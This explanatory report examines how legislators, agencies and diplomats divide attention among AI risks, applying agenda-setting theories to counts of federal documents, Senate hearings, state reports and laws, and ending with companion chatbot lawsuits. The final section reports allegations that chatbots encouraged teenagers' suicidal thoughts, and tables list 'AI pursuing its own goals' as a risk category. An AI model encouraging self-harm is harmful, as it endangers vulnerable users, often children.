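# How Regulators' Attention Is Distributed Across AI Risks

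## Theories of how issues reach regulators' agendas

Legislators, government agencies and diplomats give some AI risks far more time than others. In 2026, US state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship, romance or other personal relationship with the user, and states have passed many laws on them within two years. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, ended their thirteenth year with no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

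Since the 1960s, political scientists have studied how issues reach policy agendas, mostly in areas such as nuclear power, tobacco, pollution and landmines. Their theories differ on what matters most, and several lead to different expectations for AI.

### What counts as attention, and why it is scarce

Regulatory attention is the time and text that legislators, agencies and diplomats give an issue. It can be measured by counting bills, laws, hearings, reports or meetings. Attention differs from action. A bill that fails in committee takes drafting time and perhaps a hearing but binds nobody, and thirteen years of UN meetings on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. Attention also differs from strictness. If twenty states required chatbots to display a notice that they are machines and one country banned a product outright, counting laws would rank the notice far above the ban.

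The agenda is the short list of issues that officials are seriously considering at a given time, and agenda-setting is the process that determines which issues get on it. The list is short because officials have limited time and staff. The Texas legislature, an extreme case, holds its regular session for 140 days every two years. A committee has a fixed number of seats and one chair, who can schedule only so many bills, and a state legislator may have a handful of staff to cover everything from water rights to insurance. If a committee uses its time on chatbots, it has less time for other issues, such as hiring software.

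Theorists argue that officials have limited attention as well as limited time. Punctuated-equilibrium theory, as described in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, is based partly on political institutions and partly on "boundedly rational" decision-making, meaning that officials can think hard about only a few matters at once and handle the rest by habit. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones recall that the US government had virtually no role in health care and no national energy policy just after the Second World War, but was dealing with many more subjects at once by the end of the century. AI has since added to that list.

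### How an issue rises

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives a prominent account of how issues reach the government's agenda. It distinguishes three streams of activity that run largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, people come to see a social condition as a problem that government should address, sometimes because of a statistic, a shocking event or the failure of an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise solutions, often before anyone in power has asked for them, and drop those that would not work, would cost too much or would conflict with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the public mood, interest group activity and the make-up of the government in office.

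In Kingdon's account, a policy window opens briefly when officials recognise a problem, a workable solution is ready and the politics favour it. Someone still has to link the solution to the problem and bring both to officials before the window closes. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur.

On this account, a ready solution matters about as much as the danger. If a chatbot harms a child and drafters can adapt a disclosure or age-check rule they already use for other online services, a bill would likely follow quickly. An issue would likely wait, however grave, if experts still disagree about what a law would require, as they might over the most capable general-purpose models.

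Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's framework to AI by coding 63 strategic documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Nearly all of them discussed ethics in broad terms. But the events and indicators they cited as evidence of a problem were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical, and their concrete proposals mostly concerned research funding, data access, military needs and a skilled workforce. Privacy, transparency and trust got a fair amount of space, often on the ground that trustworthy AI would win more customers, while fairness, inequality and human rights got somewhat less.

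Schiff's tentative explanation draws on the policy stream. Privacy looks like something engineers can fix, so it meets the criterion of feasibility, whereas efforts to reduce inequality might conflict with innovation goals and so lack value acceptability in the United States. This is plausible, but the evidence is a limited guide to AI in 2026. The documents end before most people had used a chatbot, and one would expect a national strategy to focus on growth and rivalry. State bills are a different genre with different authors, so the explanation may not apply to them.

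Events that make a social harm vivid, of which Schiff found few, are central to the work of Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied the politics of disasters. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines these "focusing events" as sudden, rare and harmful. They can reveal harms that officials had overlooked, mobilise people around a policy failure and create an opportunity for change. According to the article, their effects vary over time and across policy domains, so an AI failure need not have the same effect as an oil spill.

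If focusing events drive attention, deaths linked to chatbots should reach regulators' agendas first, followed roughly by biased screening programs and then catastrophe from future models, whatever the actual size of each risk. A death after months of conversation with a chatbot has a date, a victim and a family who can testify. A screening program that turns away qualified applicants of one race slightly more often than those of another may do harm every day without producing a focusing event, because no single applicant can see the pattern. Catastrophe from a future model has not happened, so campaigners can point only to forecasts, laboratory tests and near misses.

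### Bursts, venues and fading interest

Kingdon's theory is about the moment when an issue reaches the agenda. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones were more interested in the long periods between such moments, and in why they end so abruptly. They observe that most policy hardly changes from year to year but occasionally changes a great deal, as with Medicare in 1965, welfare reform, or a settlement that cost the tobacco industry hundreds of billions of dollars. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

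Two mechanisms produce this pattern of long stability and sudden change. In negative feedback, pressure in one direction prompts pressure in the other. When a congressional committee drifts too far towards the groups it favours, the full chamber pulls it back, and when a decision goes against business, business mobilises. In positive feedback, a change prompts more change in the same direction. Political leaders notice that the public cares about drug prices and talk about them, which makes the public care more, and the leaders then talk about them more. Baumgartner and Jones hold that the two mechanisms do not operate at the same time on the same issue, which is why an issue can seem fixed for a decade and then change rapidly within a year.

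Policy shifts often involve a change of venue, meaning a change in which body has authority over an issue. In a 1991 article on civilian nuclear power, Baumgartner and Jones argued that an industry can be surrounded by institutions that accept its view of itself, while people who dislike this arrangement look for another institution that will be receptive to a different view. For example, one body may see a reactor as a source of cheap energy and another as a hazard. Tobacco policy followed this route, mostly through legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied. States also acted before the national government on welfare.

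This suggests that AI bills should arrive in clumps. The fifty US state legislatures can act independently and copy each other's text, so one state's law makes the next more likely. A jump from five bills to a hundred may therefore result more from copying than from an increase in harm. An international body that decides by consensus is a nearly pure case of negative feedback, because any country that dislikes a proposal can block it. If venue matters, the same risk should fare differently in different bodies. This can be tested with autonomous weapons, which come up both at the UN and in national legislatures.

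None of this guarantees that attention lasts. Anthony Downs, in a 1972 article on the environment, "Up and Down with Ecology", proposed that public interest in a domestic problem tends to pass through five stages:

1. a pre-problem stage, in which the condition exists but the public takes little notice;
2. alarmed discovery, together with enthusiasm about solving it;
3. a realisation of what serious progress would cost;
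4. a gradual decline of interest;
5. a post-problem stage, in which other issues have taken its place.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared this cycle with the record of US federal organisations and found that organisational activity peaked during or immediately after the peak of public concern. A campaign that needs ten years to prepare its bill may therefore miss the period when governments seem most likely to reorganise.

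The third stage of Downs's cycle, when people realize how much solving the problem would cost, is the one to look for in AI. Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine costs a company little, so enthusiasm for such a rule can turn into law before anyone considers the cost. Auditing every hiring or lending system costs much more, and the companies that would pay for it know this early. A surge of bills is therefore weak evidence of lasting interest if legislators have so far chosen cheap measures. But the cycle is hard to refute in the short run, because an issue that is still rising may be in stage two.

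### Issues that never come up

All the theories so far start from issues that somebody managed to raise. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticised scholars who looked for power only in the decisions that officials visibly make. They argued that power also operates through "nondecision-making", which limits decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For example, a council may never vote on a factory's smoke because everyone knows not to bring it up.

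Their definition of power is stricter than the everyday one. A has power over B when their wishes conflict and B complies for fear of losing something B values more than what B gives up by complying. They give the example of an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man halts because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun was irrelevant and the sentry exercised no power. Similarly, a legislature that never regulates a technology such as AI may be afraid of the industry or may simply agree with it, and the two cases look the same from outside.

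Bachrach and Baratz also discuss what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills that Congress will like wins every vote without showing any power over Congress. By the same reasoning, a legislator who expects a veto may never file a bill, and diplomats who expect a military power to refuse a binding text may propose something weaker from the start. Counts of bills or votes miss this kind of blocking because it happens before a bill is filed or a vote is held.

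This also makes the theory hard to use. Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the concept conflates issues that somebody covertly suppressed with issues that the general bias of a system leaves out, and that it does little to help empirical research. The objection has force, because if every issue's absence from the agenda is evidence of hidden power, no absence could count against the theory. Researchers can test the idea only where they can compare places with and without the suspected blocker, or can find traces such as a withdrawn draft, a veto threat or a federal attempt to override state law.

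### Who selects the causes

Advocacy groups, like officials, take up only a few issues, and in international politics their choices can determine which issues diplomats hear about at all. The political scientist Charli Carpenter noticed that campaigners had won bans on some weapons while ignoring others that seemed at least as troubling. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter 2011) compared landmines and blinding lasers, which were subject to international norms, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, for which campaigners were not seriously considering norms at the time.

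The usual explanations looked to states, or to "norm entrepreneurs", the committed individuals who first raise a cause. Carpenter looked to the few organisations with the most connections in an advocacy network, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. In *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks* (2011), a blog post announcing the article, Carpenter wrote that "it matters which organizations take up the issue". Smaller groups follow the best-connected organisations and governments listen to them, so a cause that those organisations decline rarely gets far. Their choice of which causes the network will take up is called agenda vetting.

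How do such organisations choose? Carpenter and co-authors put the question to practitioners in a series of focus groups, and reported the answers in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014). The practitioners worked on human security, a field that spans conflict, development, human rights, health and the environment. They named five sets of factors:

- the attributes of the entrepreneur who brings the issue;
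- the attributes of the organisation that might adopt it;
- the broader political context;
- the attributes of the issue itself;
- relations within the network.

When practitioners judged specific candidate issues, they cited the last two much more consistently than the others. According to a summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, practitioners who were asked in general terms said that the concerns of donors, governments and the media mattered most. When asked about particular neglected issues, they said instead that the issue was too controversial, too hard to measure, or too much in conflict with causes the network already championed. Child soldiers were on the network's agenda, but gang violence, traffic accidents and care of the elderly were not. Focus groups record what people are willing to say in front of colleagues, so donors may matter more than these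 answers suggest. The change in answers is still informative because the same people gave both.

Landmines and depleted uranium illustrate the theory. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that landmines killed or maimed 26,000 people a year in the 1990s, mostly unarmed civilians. Nongovernmental organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and human rights, development, refugee and medical relief groups joined it. In December 1997 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa that prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. The United States ignored the talks at first and later proposed five amendments that would have weakened the text. The other participants rejected them and went ahead with the treaty.

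Depleted uranium is a by-product of uranium enrichment that armies use in armour-piercing ammunition. A coalition, ICBUW, has lobbied for a ban since 2003, citing the toxic and radioactive dust that the rounds leave behind. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter explained why the leading organisations had not made it a priority. The issue falls between health, environment and arms control, so it does not clearly belong to any of them. Leading groups also prefer causes in which testimony, statistics and a clear causal link support one another, and here there was plenty of testimony about cancers and birth defects but few large epidemiological studies. Carpenter's map of campaign memberships in 2012 showed that the coalition's members had more ties to the nuclear and environmental movements than to the mainstream of humanitarian disarmament. Norwegian funding and an alliance with the Dutch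 peace organisation PAX later improved its access. Even so, *No Future for DU* (2018), a briefing by PAX and ICBUW, was still published for a biennial General Assembly resolution, and its main objective was formal obligations to reduce the risks after a conflict.

The comparison does not clearly support the gatekeeper theory, because landmines had tens of thousands of obvious victims and depleted uranium did not. A theory about visible victims would also predict that landmines got more attention. A chemist who commented under Carpenter's post argued that depleted uranium was hazardous mainly as a heavy metal, that the evidence of lasting harm was largely anecdotal, and that food, shelter and clearing explosives should come first. If so, the neglect was roughly correct. Carpenter replied, fairly, that the evidence would not appear until some organisation carried out serious studies. Neglect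 can sustain itself this way, because an issue without attention gets no money for the studies that could win it attention.

The case of autonomous weapons distinguishes the two theories better, because the leading groups took up the issue before anyone had deployed the weapons. *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter's article in World Politics Review, points out that there was no comparable campaign to ban piloted drones, which the public did know about. In a discussion of the book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter granted that many factors besides networks matter, but argued that their effect often depends on how people link an issue to others already on the agenda.

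It is unclear whether vetting works the same way in state legislatures. A children's charity or civil rights organisation can draw attention to an AI risk by adding it to its programme. But a single legislator can file a bill after one phone call from a constituent, without anyone having to persuade a network, so gatekeepers are probably weaker there than in Geneva or New York.

### Six rival explanations

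Most of these theories can account for any one case after the fact. They become useful when set against several cases at once, where the explanations that follow from them lead to different expectations:

- Visible victims may decide the matter. Risks with identifiable victims, above all children, should then run ahead of risks that show up only in statistics or forecasts.
- The venue may decide it. The same risk should then get much more law from bodies that can act alone and copy one another than from a single crowded or divided one.
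- Existing legal categories may decide it. A risk that fits child protection, consumer law or criminal law should move faster than one for which drafters must invent the concepts.
- Organised opposition may decide it. Attention should then stall, or bills shrink, where a measure would impose large costs on companies or agencies that know how to lobby.
- The power to block may decide it. Even a popular proposal should fail wherever a single government, chamber or executive can stop it, and should pass where nobody can.
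- News coverage may decide it. Bills and hearings should then follow a rise in stories and fall away when the stories do, whereas if officials lead the press, the order should be the reverse.

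## Counts of laws, hearings and reports by type of AI risk

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how much attention each risk gets. Researchers have counted US federal documents, hearings, state committee reports and state laws. Their totals depend heavily on whether they count items such as a failed bill, a change to a criminal code or one section of a defence act.

### How the federal count works

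Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, looked for 24 types of AI risk in 684 US federal documents. Each document's last major activity, such as introduction or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents include bills that never passed as well as statutes, executive orders and agency guidance, so the counts measure attention, not the law in force.

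The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that launched in July 2024 and is based at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that the archive includes only documents that address AI directly and substantively. It therefore excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which is broad enough to bear on discriminatory software, but would include a federal guidance document that applied the Act to AI.

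The 24 types of risk come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a database whose compilers drew on 74 earlier frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, gave every document one of three scores for every risk:

- 1 if the document does not mention the risk;
- 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures;
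- 3 if it sets out comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

A document counts towards a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a bill that creates an AI oversight office does not count towards "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that score 2 or 3 on a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that score 3. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 64 documents scored 2 and 48 scored 3, so breadth is 112/684, or 16%, and depth is 48/112, or 43%.

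The project team chose Claude, a language model, to score the documents after a pilot. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the pilot compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small test for a method that then produced more than 16,000 scores. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the patterns as indicative and is still running a systematic validation. A gap of 332 documents to nine would remain even with many scoring errors, but a gap of 91 to 82 might not.

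### What federal documents mention, and in how much detail

The table gives the results for 14 of the 24 risks.

| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Unreliable or incapable systems | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
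| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 | 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 24 | 29% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
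| Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |

Almost half of the documents mention security weaknesses, meaning flaws that let attackers break into or manipulate an AI system, but few go into detail. Three times as many documents mention security weaknesses as mention weapons and cyberattacks, but only one and a half times as many set out detailed measures. Only 38 documents mention toxic content, but 17 of them discuss it at length. At the bottom of the table, nine documents mention harms that arise when several AI systems interact, and none considers whether AI systems might have interests that deserve protection.

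Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they fit established regulatory categories, as privacy and system security do. Coverage tends to be thin where a harm is technically or politically complex, builds up gradually or has no obvious responsible party. This supports the idea that existing legal categories matter, although the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the pattern. Competitive dynamics fits the explanation less well. It covers the danger that developers or states racing for advantage will release unsafe systems, and 251 documents are counted as mentioning it even though it has no established legal category. It seems unlikely that so many federal documents discuss this danger, and some probably only call for the United States to win the race.

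The categories also fit the cases that follow rather poorly. The weapons category, with 112 documents, covers malware, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the number for autonomous weapons alone must be lower. Sexual deepfakes fall mostly under fraud and manipulation, because that category includes "humiliating or sexual imagery", while child sexual abuse material counts as toxic content. Overreliance covers both emotional dependence on a chatbot and trusting an AI system's advice in a medical emergency. Of the five cases, only algorithmic discrimination has its own categories, which are unfair discrimination (87 documents) and unequal performance across groups (84).

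The appendix also swaps the definitions of the fraud and weapons categories. This looks like a printing slip, since the original MIT list has them in the right order and the study's discussion uses the fraud category to mean fraud. If the language model worked from the swapped definitions, the weapons figure would be 160 documents, or 23%.

### Attention to a sector is not attention to a risk

Hung and colleagues scored the same documents for 14 sectors of the economy and government. National security was the most common, with 415 documents (61%), and 282 of those described in detail how AI in the sector should be governed. Only 112 documents in the full set mention the weapons category, so at least 303 of the 415 national security documents do not. A document can deal with AI in the armed forces by funding research, training staff or protecting software, without treating any weapon as a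 risk.

AGORA's counting method also raises the national security figure. Arnold and colleagues divide large packages into separate items, and their standard example is the annual defence authorisation act, a huge law with AI provisions scattered through it. An act with twenty such provisions could count as twenty documents, while a stand-alone bill on chatbots counts as one. Hung and colleagues then weight each document equally, whether it is a major executive order or a narrow clause. The archive cannot include classified documents, and their absence would lower the figure.

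The study's main purpose was to compare the attention each sector gets with how vulnerable experts think it is. For each pair of a sector and a risk, the researchers put the experts' rating, which runs from 1 to 5, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

gap = (rating − 1)/4 − share of documents

For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, a score of 5 that converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Each sector's overall gap is the root mean square of its 24 gaps, which gives large gaps extra weight. Finance had the widest overall gap. Finance and health care stood out when the researchers also took account of depth.

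These scores have no natural zero. A document on fraud need not discuss banks, and nearly all pairs of risk and sector show a gap because experts rated most sectors at least moderately vulnerable. Hung and colleagues therefore present the scores as a ranking of sectors, not an estimate of how much regulation is missing.

Banks and hospitals are already heavily regulated whether or not they use AI, and AGORA leaves out most of that regulation. A sector or risk that looks neglected in AI-specific documents may therefore be adequately covered by general law. This applies to discrimination, which civil rights law already addresses, and to fraud, which is illegal with or without AI. It applies less to harms that older law didn't anticipate, such as AI systems colluding with one another.

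### How the counts compare with experts' concerns

The vulnerability ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the following five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

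Five risks had the highest average severity, all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The differences are so small that their order means little. The average probability of catastrophe varied more, from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, with weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. These figures assume that governments and companies carry on as they are. With cost-effective countermeasures, the experts put the probability at about 12% for both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks.

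Hung and colleagues did not compare severity with attention, but both sets of figures use the same 24 risks, so they can be compared. By breadth of coverage in federal documents, competitive dynamics ranks fourth, dangerous capabilities ninth, weapons tenth and false information eleventh. Power centralisation, the concentration of wealth and control in whoever owns powerful AI, ranks twenty-first. One of the 684 federal documents covers it in detail, although 23.5% of the experts named it among their three greatest concerns, a larger share than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. This is the widest mismatch among the risks the experts rated most severe.

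This does not show that Congress has its priorities wrong. Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each risk was and who should deal with it, but not which countermeasures would work. Legislators might agree that concentrated power is dangerous but have no bill they think would help, as Kingdon's account of ready solutions would predict. The experts' probabilities may also be too high. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than proven forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so some averages are based on far fewer than 272 opinions.

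Overreliance, the category that includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth in severity. All the experts could name three concerns from the full list, but only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem more salient, or that the severity scale leaves out something the experts care about. If legislators respond to what worries well-informed people in general, a surge of chatbot bills is less surprising than it seems from the severity ranking.

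### The baseline from 2016 to 2020

Schiff's study covers 63 federal strategy documents written before chatbots became popular. Innovation appeared as a theme in 59 documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37, but innovation was the most-mentioned theme in 40, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. Security or military problems came up in 54 documents, fairness and bias in 41, and human or civil rights in 25. Ten documents cited a scandal, disaster or protest, while 40 cited a more conventional event such as a technical advance. Warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had been prominent in the press, but the federal documents rarely repeated them.

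Fairness and bias appear in 65% of Schiff's documents, while unfair discrimination appears in 13% of the later set. Most of this difference could come from the kinds of documents in each set rather than from a large drop in attention. Schiff coded about 2,300 pages across 63 documents, an average of more than 35 pages each, and a long strategy paper can briefly cover almost every topic. The later set includes single sections of bills. Comparing ranks is therefore safer than comparing percentages, and security came up more often than fairness in both periods.

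Schiff's evidence is limited because one person did all the coding. Nearly all the documents also came from the executive branch, so they cannot show what members of Congress were discussing at the time.

### Hearings in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Going by their titles, the first three were about rules, principles and legislation for AI, and the other three were about the future of journalism, deepfakes in elections and the views of industry insiders.

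If hearings are classified only by their titles, one of the six concerned disinformation, one concerned AI's effect on the news industry, and four were general. None of the titles mentions discrimination, weapons, chatbots or catastrophe.

Hearing titles are a crude guide to the risks discussed, which included catastrophe. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of the fear that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. A count of titles would miss both remarks, as well as any discussion of bias in a hearing on general rules.

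Leach focused on how the participants talked about AI and found three recurring beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead. Leach argues that witnesses from the technology industry promoted these beliefs and senators adopted them. Blumenthal responded to calls for a pause in AI development by saying, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, and counts ten of the 16 as industry representatives.

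Leach interprets this as the industry narrowing the range of options, much as Bachrach and Baratz described. But the hearings did touch on a pause. Blumenthal raised the idea in order to dismiss it, and two witnesses at the second hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for one. Blumenthal may have been deferring to the industry, or he may have judged the politics correctly. Leach also set out to find industry framings and did not compare these hearings with others that had few industry witnesses, so the study shows that senators and companies used similar language but not who persuaded whom.

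### What state AI committees discuss

Many states set up committees to study AI before legislating, and their reports show what legislators and officials thought worth discussing at that stage. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found committees in 31 states and published reports from 18 of them. They recorded every risk the reports mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with 65 research documents in an earlier version of the MIT database, which they treated as a sample of the academic literature.

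| Type of risk | State reports that mention it (of 18) | Share of research literature |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 11 | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 9 | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 9 | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 8 | 40% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 5 | 32% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 2 | 25% |
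| Loss of human agency | 1 | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0 | 48% |

The report counts here are whole numbers calculated from the paper's percentages. For weapons and cyberattacks, the paper's table has 16% and its text has 13%. No whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%, so three reports is almost certainly right.

None of the 18 reports mentions AI pursuing its own goals, meaning systems that act against the intentions of their designers or users. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if each report had a 48% chance of raising the subject, all 18 would miss it only about once in 130,000 tries. But the comparison with research documents is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The research documents were included in the database because they were written to classify AI risks, so they list many. Some of the state reports are only five pages long, and they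 weren't commissioned to catalogue risks.

The objection explains why the reports mention fewer risks overall, but not why they mention some risks much more often than the researchers do. Half of the reports mention unequal performance across groups, compared with 17% of the literature, and half mention lack of transparency, compared with 33%. The committees' tasks are a likely reason. Ten of the reports were partly about how state government could use AI. An agency that might buy software to screen applicants has a more immediate reason to ask whether it works equally well for everyone than to ask whether a future model might deceive its developers.

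Industry influence might also help explain why the reports dwell more on benefits than on risks. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. For AI in government services, the researchers gave benefits 30 of a possible 36 points for depth of discussion, and risks 21. For agriculture, they found no discussion of risks. Industry influence is a weaker explanation for the silence on AI pursuing its own goals, because some leading AI companies discuss catastrophic risk openly, as Altman did in the Senate.

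Almost all the reports date from 2023 to 2025, so they reflect what state officials were thinking before the sessions of 2026.

### How many state laws there are depends on who counts

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), from the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 laws on data centres in 2026 by 1 July. They had enacted 121 and 27 by the same date in 2025, and 159 and 37 by the end of that year. Twenty-nine states had enacted an AI law by July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier. Of the 21 that had not, ten were still in session, so the totals for the full year should be higher.

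The fall in the number of states may be partly due to pressure for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order said federal preemption should not cover some areas, including child safety and data centres, and states have been active in both. Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. Brennen also found no simple link between whether a state had passed an AI law and its party control or federal broadband funding.

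Counting data-centre laws as AI laws raises the 2026 total by about a quarter, from 109 to 137, and changes which risks seem neglected. Only 38 of the 684 federal documents mention environmental harm from AI, and two set out detailed measures. States passed 28 data-centre laws in six months, although many concern who pays for the electricity and fewer concern the environment itself. Alabama now reviews large electricity contracts, for instance, and Idaho limits the sources from which data centres can buy cooling water. An issue that few federal documents mention can therefore be a major subject for states, where residents complain to their legislators about power bills.

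The choice of which bills to track makes a much larger difference. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025, while other trackers put the number above 1,000. Gluck and colleagues, who work for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data and privacy law, tracked bills that could affect companies that develop or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, most bills on elections, housing, agriculture or workforce training, and all updates to criminal statutes. Their count would therefore exclude a bill that makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes. As of October 2025, they had counted 20 enacted or nearly enacted laws that directly affected companies, about an eighth of New York University's total for the year.

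Counting laws instead of bills can reverse the order of risks. In the same 2025 data, bills on automated systems that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, made up 11.7% of the total, and bills on chatbots made up 3.8%. But no state enacted a new stand-alone law on automated decisions that year, while chatbots were among the most common subjects of the laws that passed.

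Counts also depend on when they are taken. Democrats introduced more than 75% of the AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked. At one point in the session, Republicans had introduced close to 75% of the bills enacted by then, but their share fell to 41% after California passed a large batch.

Most of the increase in chatbot bills must be real, however, and not a result of different definitions. A share of 3.8% comes to eight or nine chatbot bills in 2025, and the total would have been under 30 even if every health bill in that count had been about chatbots. Brennen counts more than 100 bills on companion chatbots alone in 2026. Both trackers should include these bills because they put duties on companies.

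## Companion chatbots

### Deaths and the first lawsuits

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. He had been confiding for months in a companion chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk with simulated characters. According to court documents described by the ABA Journal, he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and it encouraged him. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Rogers (2026), writing for the bill-tracking company BillTrack50, discusses his case alongside that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had also been using a companion app.

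Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* reports that his parents allege the chatbot told him to end his life. They sued its maker, OpenAI, and their suit extended the issue beyond products sold as companions, because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant.

By March 2026 there were 13 such cases, most of them brought by parents of children who had harmed themselves or tried to, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). The complaints repeatedly allege that the chatbots' design makes users emotionally dependent, for example through features that reward long sessions, and that safety features such as age checks and parental controls are weak or missing.

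Character.AI and Google settled several of the suits in January 2026, and the terms of the Setzer settlement are secret. A settlement ends a case before a court decides whether the chatbot caused the death, so legislators have been working mostly from allegations. In Setzer's case, though, the family had transcripts of the conversations.

### Hearings in Congress and the laws of 2025

In September 2025, parents testified about chatbots before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime. According to *AI Hearings* (2025), a digest of congressional business by the law firm Akin Gump, the Republican chair, Josh Hawley, accused AI companies of putting profit before safety and argued that victims should be able to sue. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had led the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023, asked for testing before release and suggested that the law treat AI as a product.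 The other three hearings in the digest covered preemption, AI and the economy, and AI in finance.

A House subcommittee on oversight and investigations followed on 18 November with a hearing on chatbots and mental health. LaCasse's *US House subcommittee seeks answers to mental health issues* describes members taking turns lamenting cases of psychosis and suicide after long use of chatbots. Representative Yvette Clarke, the senior Democrat, said that some children could no longer tell a human relationship from the one they believed they had with a chatbot. The questions suggested ample room for a bipartisan bill.

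By then two states had laws on companion chatbots. New York passed its law through the state budget in spring 2025, before the Raine family sued and before either hearing, and it took effect on 5 November. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions*, operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, direct the user to a crisis service, and regularly remind users that they are talking to an AI.

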